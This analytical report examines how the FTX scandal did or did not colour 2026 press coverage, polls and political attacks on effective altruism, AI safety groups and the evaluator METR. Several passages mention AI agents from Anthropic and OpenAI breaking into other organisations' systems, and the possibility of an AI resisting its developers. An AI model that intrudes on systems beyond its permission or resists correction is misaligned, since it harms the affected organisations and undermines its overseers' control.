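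Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported a still higher figure, with 73% very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Asked which worried them more, 52% said people using AI to harm humanity and 33% said AI agents acting on their own. The four-step argument is about AI agents acting on their own, so many of the 73% may be worried about something else.

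Fear of AI was more common on the right in 2023 but is now more common on the left. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll in May 2023, 70% of Trump voters thought AI could threaten humankind, compared with 60% of Biden voters. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern has since risen from 42% to 61% among liberals, while going from 45% to 44% among conservatives. Donald Trump's support for fast AI development is a more obvious reason for this split than FTX's bankruptcy four years earlier.

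Most people still don't treat the danger as urgent. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reported a poll of 3,008 registered voters from May and June. Of these, 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, including 25% who left AI out of their top two issues and about 2% who included it. The poll came before the September warnings, and that 2% share may have grown since.

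A Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September 2026 found that 69% of respondents had followed the news of AI companies calling for a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. A similar share had heard of Bankman-Fried's arrest, but this story was about AI. The Reuters report dated AI's arrival "onto the national stage" to the launch of ChatGPT. It also quoted Evan Hubinger, who put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within the next decade at more than 10%. Hubinger had been in the news in November 2022 as an effective altruist condemning fraud, but Reuters now introduced him only as an Anthropic scientist.

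## FTX in later press and political arguments about AI risk

In September 2026, Reuters introduced Hubinger without mentioning effective altruism, but other writers that month still brought up FTX. Some mentioned Bankman-Fried only to remind readers what effective altruism was, not to make an argument about AI. Others cited him as evidence that effective altruists have bad judgement, or argued that an organisation that once received FTX money can't be independent.

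### From the pause letter to the fight over state laws

The public could learn of the 2023 warnings about AI from coverage that did not mention FTX, such as Reuters' story that May on public fear of AI. FTX came up in October, when its bankruptcy estate sought to subpoena the Center for AI Safety, the group behind the extinction statement, for information about payments rather than the danger of AI.

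Effective altruism got bad publicity twice in about two weeks in November 2023. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried on 2 November. On 17 November OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid, and he returned within days after most of the staff threatened to leave. Two of the directors who removed him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to effective altruism, and some investors and commentators blamed the movement. People in the AI industry had more reason to resent the dismissal than FTX, because it nearly broke up a company that many of them worked for, invested in or depended on. If the movement's reputation in Silicon Valley fell that winter, nobody can say how much of the decline was due to Bankman-Fried.

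Reporters also covered AI safety funding in Washington. In its winter 2024 issue, the British magazine New Humanist reported that the RAND Corporation, a think tank that played a key role in drafting President Biden's executive order on AI, had received $15 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023. Open Philanthropy had also paid the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in senior political positions, which a biosecurity researcher described to Politico as an "epic infiltration". None of this money came from FTX. Bankman-Fried appears earlier in the article, first as a student whom MacAskill persuaded to earn to give, and then to illustrate "the pitfalls of expected value" as a way of reasoning. Readers could object to one foundation paying for so many advisers without ever having heard of him.

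The magazine's writer was surprisingly mild about the scandal, and thought FTX had tarnished effective altruism but that people still didn't see most of the community as particularly controversial. The writer was more worried about longtermists' influence on AI companies and governments. Wenar had criticized the movement earlier that year, and was much less forgiving of the philosophers who had advised Bankman-Fried.

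New Humanist also recalled that a month after Bankman-Fried's arrest, Torres found a 1996 email in which Nick Bostrom had endorsed a racist statement about intelligence. Bostrom apologised, and in April 2024 Oxford closed his Future of Humanity Institute, citing a review of how best to organise its research. If someone lost trust in the people warning about AI in early 2023, the reason may have been that email rather than FTX.

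Opponents of AI regulation had an obvious chance to use the FTX scandal during California's 2024 fight over SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety precautions for the largest AI models. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored the bill, and several big AI companies opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September, objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. That may not have been his real reason, but the companies' opposition explains the veto well enough without FTX.

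In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. This suggests that the FTX scandal had not made AI regulation disreputable. But the vote is weak evidence about AI safety in particular, since many senators were thinking about children's safety or states' rights.

### "Americanism, not effective altruism"

In September 2026 effective altruism became a target of the American government. DataRepublican's *I mapped 25+ GB of Effective Altruism material. Here's what I learned* gives a participant's account of how the campaign against it began on X. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced his resignation in a post saying that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Prominent Democrats, AI executives and safety researchers quoted the post. Right-wing accounts suspected they were coordinating,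 began looking into who funded AI safety work, and kept finding the label "effective altruism". By this account, opponents came to the philosophy through a warning about AI, whereas many readers in November 2022 had started with a bankrupt donor and gone on to his philosophy and then to AI.

The government joined in after Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower development in an essay. Futrelle (2026) wrote in *What’s the Matter With Effective Altruism?*, an article in The Nation, that the essay sent chip stocks plunging. Donald Trump responded by calling AI risk a hoax and alleging a conspiracy against AI and data centres that pleased only China. The Defense Department's research office posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and its head, Emil Michael, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. Gold (2026) reported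 in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy.

Reporters quoted these officials criticising effective altruism on grounds other than Sam Bankman-Fried's crimes. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, an explainer for Axios, summarised the administration's case as a fear that AI safety would make America fall behind China. Axios also obtained a White House memo that, according to *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (2026) in the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color, attacked the movement as alarmist, globalist and cult-like. AFP quoted another line of the memo, which accused effective altruists of preferring "shrimp over families", a reference to their concern for farmed animals. The loss of FTX customers' deposits would do little to help an official persuade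 voters that effective altruists are unpatriotic.

Those who brought up FTX were mostly journalists, and they usually used it as a label. Scribner gave it one line, under the heading "Flashback", which said Bankman-Fried had been the movement's standard bearer before his conviction damaged its reputation. ABC Color also gave it one sentence, describing a hard blow to the movement's image. Mother Jones' *The Trump administration’s hard-on for AI, explained* (2026) remarked that an imprisoned fraudster "isn't, itself, a great advertisement" for a philosophy, then returned to the administration.

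Futrelle's article has a photograph at the top of Bankman-Fried at a press conference in Miami in 2021, with a caption calling him the movement's "fraud-addled poster boy". The opening paragraphs are about Trump, the stock market and the Pentagon. The photograph and caption would have led somebody who only glanced at the page to connect the AI dispute with fraud, although the article's account of the dispute did not involve fraud. The Nation and Mother Jones are left-wing magazines that were attacking Trump, so his supporters were not the only ones using this association.

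Torres had used Bankman-Fried as evidence against effective altruism in 2022, and did so again in 2026. *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (Torres, 2026) began its case with what Torres called the most obvious point, that the movement "produced" Bankman-Fried. MacAskill did recruit him over lunch in 2012. But the movement has also produced many thousands of donors who committed no fraud, so one fraudster is weak evidence of what its ideas usually do to people. The best reply is that the movement was counting on Bankman-Fried's fund for a large part of its longtermist grants, and a movement that depends on a few very rich people can't dismiss one of them as a statistical exception.

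Torres worried that Anthropic's stock-market flotation would give effective altruists billions of dollars more. The FTX episode is relevant to that worry because the movement once accepted a fortune without adequate checks, which gives outsiders a reason to ask what has changed. The episode has no bearing on whether Coxon was right.

### METR and the charge of dependence

The argument about independence centred on METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. Amodei had proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with the same access as employees. Anthropic had also just signed an eight-week agreement with METR to investigate four incidents in which Anthropic's models had broken into other organisations' systems. It was therefore reasonable to ask whether METR would report bad news about Anthropic.

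In an X post of 14 September, Kevin Bass (2026), a writer on Substack, argued that METR depends on foundations whose wealth consists largely of Anthropic shares. These shares came from Dustin Moskovitz. If METR harmed Anthropic, Bass reasoned, the shares would fall and METR's funders would have less to give. The same funders support the Tarbell Center, which pays for journalism about AI, so in his view they were selling both the problem and its solution. They could fund more warnings about AI as Anthropic grew, whether or not the danger was growing too.

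Some of his figures are shakier than he suggested. He put the shares at more than $7.7 billion. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* cites an estimate by Forbes that Moskovitz and his wife had donated up to 0.8% of the company, which investors valued at $965 billion in May 2026. That gives

0.8% × $965 billion = $7.7 billion,

so the sum that Bass treated as a minimum is close to the maximum implied by the estimate. The head of Coefficient Giving denied that the shares had literally gone to his organisation, and METR says it takes no money from AI companies, though they give it substantial free use of their models. Bass's claim that the evaluator is "on Anthropic's payroll" is false if one takes it literally.

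His underlying worry is still fair. Moskovitz answered that he gets no personal benefit from shares held by a foundation, but the people who run a foundation and the groups that depend on its grants may care very much how large it is. They may also care whether AI kills everybody, which would give them a strong reason to want honest tests. An outsider can't tell from a list of grants which motive is stronger. It would be more informative to see whether METR's findings about Anthropic are harsher or milder than those of evaluators with other funders.

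Protos reported that several readers of the post had "SBF flashbacks", and it listed what Amodei had in common with Bankman-Fried. It said both were curly-haired billionaires with a highly valued company, little-known investment vehicles, lobbyists, friendly non-profits and a media campaign. Much of that list would fit many American technology companies. FTX's crime was stealing customers' deposits, and Protos acknowledged that nobody was accusing Amodei of anything similar.

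The site's other article, on Amazon's stake in Anthropic, used the $1.25 million that METR's parent organisation had received from FTX and later returned. Protos also quoted David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, telling Amodei to "stop pretending METR is independent". METR had announced $71 million in new commitments over the previous six months, so even if it had received the FTX grant itself and kept every dollar, the grant would have been worth only

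$1.25 million ÷ $71 million = 1.8%

of that half-year's new funding. An old gift can make a recipient grateful to a donor or afraid of losing the next one. Bankman-Fried is in prison and has no next grant to offer, so the gift creates no present conflict of interest. Moskovitz's shares might.

The conservative columnist David Strom relied on FTX most heavily. Strom (2026), in *Sam Bankman-Fried Is the Spiritual (and Financial) Godfather of Anthropic AI*, argued that one circle of friends ran both Anthropic and the non-profits pushing for Amodei's vision of AI safety rules, and that any claim of independence was "entirely made up". His main financial evidence was the $580 million funding round that Bankman-Fried led. He quoted a post in which a group called the Innovation Council said Amodei was copying Bankman-Fried's tactics to win a "regulatory monopoly". Strom added that Bankman-Fried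 had also lobbied for regulation of his own industry while giving heavily to Democrats.

The funding round shows that Anthropic once had a criminal investor. The bankruptcy estate sold those shares in 2024, so neither he nor FTX has any say in the company. The comparison of tactics is more interesting, because established firms do sometimes ask for rules that keep out smaller rivals. But honest companies ask for regulation too, and a proposal isn't bad just because a fraudster also asked for regulation. Strom didn't test the charge, which would require working out whether Amodei's plan would cost Anthropic's competitors more than it would cost Anthropic.

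The table compares these arguments with two other attacks on METR from the same fortnight, The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026) and Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026).

| Source | Main grounds for doubting independence | Part played by FTX |
|---|---|---|
| Bass | METR's funders own Anthropic shares | None in the case against METR |
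| Protos on Bass's post | The same, as Bass's allegation | A comparison between Amodei and Bankman-Fried |
| The Blaze | Former housemates, a marriage, university ties to effective altruism | None |
| Strom | A circle of friends with shared money and beliefs | Headline and main financial evidence |
| Foundation for Freedom Online | The politics of METR's chief executive; work with RAND, which gets government money | None in its summary |
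| Protos on Amazon's stake | An old grant; staff and funders from effective altruism | Headline and main evidence |

Critics could evidently allege a conflict of interest without FTX. Bass's post had nearly 5 million views when Protos wrote about it, more than enough to make METR's finances a public issue. The Blaze took most of its evidence from the New York Post and found enough in Amodei's family and friendships to make the charge. FTX gave headline writers a name some readers would recognise, but it was weaker evidence of a conflict than the facts other critics already had.

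### The explainers of autumn 2026

Newspapers again had to explain effective altruism to people who had never heard of it. Because this story was about a fight over AI, they no longer mentioned AI at the end of a list of strange causes.

AFP's explainer of early October, published in The Standard, begins with Amodei and the accusation that effective altruism fuels exaggerated fears of AI. Bankman-Fried appears about halfway through, as a champion of the movement who went to prison for fraud and had been an early investor in Anthropic, but the explainer doesn't mention FTX by name. AFP traced the movement's concern with AI partly to rationalism, an online community that grew up around Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned since the 2000s that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity. The history is good, but AFP told readers no more than Tiku had in 2022 about why such an AI would do so.

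The New Republic also published an explainer that October that opens with FTX's "spectacular collapse". In November 2022, the magazine had only mocked the fear of AI, both in its article on inequality and in *Effective Altruism Is Bunk, Crypto Is Bad for the Planet*. Four years later, its writer went straight from the bankruptcy to the struggle over AI safety policy, and could assume that readers already knew about that struggle.

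The New Republic then used Bankman-Fried as evidence of bad judgement. It said he seems to have convinced himself that utilitarianism could justify buying the island nation of Nauru as a doomsday bunker for a few effective altruists. It also recalled his admission to a journalist that his altruism had been a cover for seeking wealth and power. These examples don't fit together well. If his altruism was a cover, we can learn little from his strange plans about where altruistic reasoning leads, and if he meant it, the admission was false. Either way, whether to buy Nauru is a different question from whether an AI system might resist its developers.

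The Economist changed the most. Its November 2022 article on Bankman-Fried's downfall mentioned AI in one sentence, without explaining it. In October 2026 it put effective altruism on its cover. Its leading article, which also appeared in Hindustan Times as *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, explained that effective altruists fear an unstoppable machine with goals "misaligned" with those of humanity, which might optimise for one fatally wrong objective. Nearly all the early explainers had left out this step about goals. The article still didn't explain why a machine with bad goals would gather power.

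The leading article also offered as evidence that OpenAI had scrapped plans to release its latest model on 28 September because it appeared too dangerous in testing, and that many recent incidents resembled scenarios effective altruists had described on blogs years before. The resemblance is not proof, since people who write enough scenarios will get some right. But The Economist's readers could now judge the scenarios against real incidents, which they could not do in 2022.

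Hindustan Times never mentions FTX or Bankman-Fried, saying only that young effective altruists made fortunes in cryptocurrency and AI. The omission is striking because the article is quite hostile. It warns that people who claim to act for trillions of future humans may end up justifying atrocities, and that some effective altruists think only they can be trusted with AI. It also complains that critics of AI "doomerism" find it easier "to play the nerd than the ball". The article could criticize both the movement's reasoning and its power, the strongest complaints after FTX, without citing the fraud.

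The comparison is imperfect because an article about a fraudster's downfall has to discuss him and can neglect AI, while a leading article about AI politics can focus on AI and leave him out. The differences between the two may reflect their subjects more than any change in The Economist's opinion.

Effective altruists disagreed about whether to bring up FTX. Peter Singer answered the Pentagon in his 20 October newsletter, *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it* (Jamil, 2026). He wrote that effective altruists had warned for a decade that AI might not follow our wishes, and cited recent break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents as confirmation. He didn't mention Bankman-Fried. The omission is consistent, because the fraud has no bearing on those break-ins, but a reader who already distrusted the movement over FTX would have found no answer to that concern.

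AFP's second article, *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (Khaleej Times, 9 November 2026), did address FTX, reporting that the movement had grown steadily until the company's collapse badly damaged it in 2022. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, acknowledged several difficult years but said "we're on an up right now", pointing to attendance at a conference in New York. He thought the attacks on the movement had made people curious. Robinson has an interest in sounding optimistic, and one well-attended conference is thin evidence of a recovery.

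### AI risk in the news without FTX

Explainers about effective altruism are a small part of what people read about AI. The warnings that provoked the September campaign came from people with inside knowledge of AI companies. Coxon had worked at Anthropic, and Amodei ran it. Later that month, Amodei and Sam Altman told the UN Security Council that no state or company could manage the risks alone, as ABC Color reported. Journalists can report any of this without explaining who Bankman-Fried was.

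DataRepublican put the views of Coxon's post at 170 million. Bass's post had nearly 5 million when Protos counted, so the warning had roughly

170 ÷ 5 = 34

times as many views as the best-known attack on METR. Views are not people, since one person can account for several, and the two counts date from different days. Even so, somebody who first heard in September 2026 that AI might kill everyone was far more likely to have heard it from a worried employee than from anyone who was writing about FTX.

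### The Altruists

On 19 November 2026, Netflix released *The Altruists*, an eight-part drama about FTX, which brought the story to a new audience. The series follows Bankman-Fried and Caroline Ellison from their meeting at a New York trading firm in 2016 to FTX's collapse. Its title refers to effective altruism, so entertainment writers had to explain the term.

All three pieces explained effective altruism without mentioning AI. Mental Floss defined the movement by its use of evidence to find the best ways of helping others, and mentioned poverty, donations and earning to give. Russo (2026), in *Crypto empire crashes in ‘The Altruists’*, called it a philosophy of using money and evidence to help as many people as possible. Grisar, in *Sam Bankman-Fried Was Caught Stealing Billions*, more bluntly described it as making obscene amounts of money and giving away as much as possible. All nine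 of the 2022 articles compared earlier had at least mentioned AI. By late 2026 human extinction from AI was national news, but someone who learned about effective altruism from these three pieces wouldn't have known it had any connection to AI.

The series seems to be mainly about a love affair. The Daily Beast's *This Crypto-Bro Nightmare Is Your Next Netflix Obsession* recounts much of the plot, including Ellison's fan fiction, the takeover of Alameda and the hidden $8 billion hole in customers' accounts, but doesn't mention the Future Fund or Anthropic. A Russian round-up of reviews, Profile's *Вышел сериал "Альтруисты"*, reports that critics at Time, The Wall Street Journal and The A.V. Club all complained that the romance crowded out the fraud. Grants to AI researchers probably got even less attention, though the eight hours of television may include a line or two about AI that no reviewer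 mentioned.

Graham Moore, who created the series, believes that Bankman-Fried and Ellison were "deeply committed altruists from day one" who talked themselves into their crimes, according to GoodTo's *STREAMING NOW!*. Mental Floss drew a similar lesson, that people can go wrong by fixing on a distant good outcome and neglecting integrity in the present. Viewers may well come to distrust people who say they will do enormous good later, and some may extend that distrust to AI companies. The Daily Beast's reviewer came close to making this connection when he grouped Bankman-Fried with Altman and Mark Zuckerberg as self-important men who broke things for a dubious cause. But he thought the subjects of two other dramas that autumn mattered more because their actions "continue to threaten the planet", and he saw the AI industry, rather than Bankman-Fried, as the current danger.

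### Other reasons for the hostility

Amodei's essay and the fall in chip stocks can explain why the administration attacked effective altruism in that particular week of September, but FTX can't, since its bankruptcy was almost four years old. Futrelle argued that spending on AI was propping up the economy and that Trump dislikes nothing more than a falling market. Companies that sell chips or computing services also had an obvious reason to dislike a call to slow down, whoever made it. According to ABC Color, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Microsoft's Satya Nadella were trying to promote a more positive message about AI to win over a public that was turning against it.

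The government had also quarrelled with Anthropic earlier in 2026, when the company refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, threatened to cancel a $200 million contract, and Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Dossier's *The Pentagon, Anthropic, and The Battle For AI Control* blamed effective altruists who think their moral calculations entitle them to overrule the government. Futrelle noted that Hegseth coined "defective altruism" during this dispute. The Pentagon therefore had a separate reason for its hostility months before anyone at the department posted a slogan.

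Much of the other criticism came from party politics, and conservatives could have found any of it persuasive even if FTX had never existed. Sacks had argued for several years that talk of AI safety was a route to global control by bureaucrats, and in May the Breitbart columnist John Nolte called effective altruists globalists who used scare tactics. The New York Post described them in September as "woke elitists" who believed in open borders. The Dossier's *What Is Effective Altruism—and Why Is It Awful?* accused the movement of putting utility above family, God and country, and dwelt on Singer's views on infanticide and on an article about killing predators to spare other animals. Shyam Sankar of Palantir, a company with close military ties, compared concern about AI safety to Marxism-Leninism, saying that both let an enlightened few restrict everyone else for their own good.

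Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, co-wrote a book arguing that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. According to Mother Jones, the New York Post published a story about his relationship with a sex writer and barely discussed his work. This was guilt by association, though it didn't involve FTX. Fred Turner, a historian of technology at Stanford, told Mother Jones that Trump habitually turns policy debates into personal name-calling. Opponents who attack people this way will use any available association, whether with a fraudulent donor, a brother-in-law or a girlfriend. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, reported that critics saw the whole campaign as a distraction from growing public concern about AI.

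FTX may still have made stories about conflicted funders more convincing to people who remember Bankman-Fried as a philanthropist who turned out to be a thief. The readers' "SBF flashbacks" suggest that this happened to some people, although they may have already distrusted Anthropic and used FTX to express that distrust.

A simple experiment could separate the two. Researchers would show people the same article on METR's finances with one paragraph added. For half of them, the paragraph would describe the FTX grant and its return. For the other half, it would describe an equally large grant from an honest donor that METR's parent had also returned. Any difference in trust between the groups would be due to FTX. It would be worth running the experiment separately on people who had and hadn't heard of Bankman-Fried, because only a fifth of American adults recognised his name in 2025.

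If FTX by itself damages trust in AI safety groups, that trust should fall when Bankman-Fried returns to the news for reasons unrelated to AI. The events of September 2026 can't test this, because the warnings, the falling share prices and the political attacks all came within days of one another. *The Altruists* offers a better test. Pollsters could ask people who watched it, and similar people who didn't, how much they trust AI safety groups and how dangerous they think AI is. If the series lowers opinion of effective altruism but changes neither answer, then even eight hours about the fraud are not enough to discredit warnings about AI.
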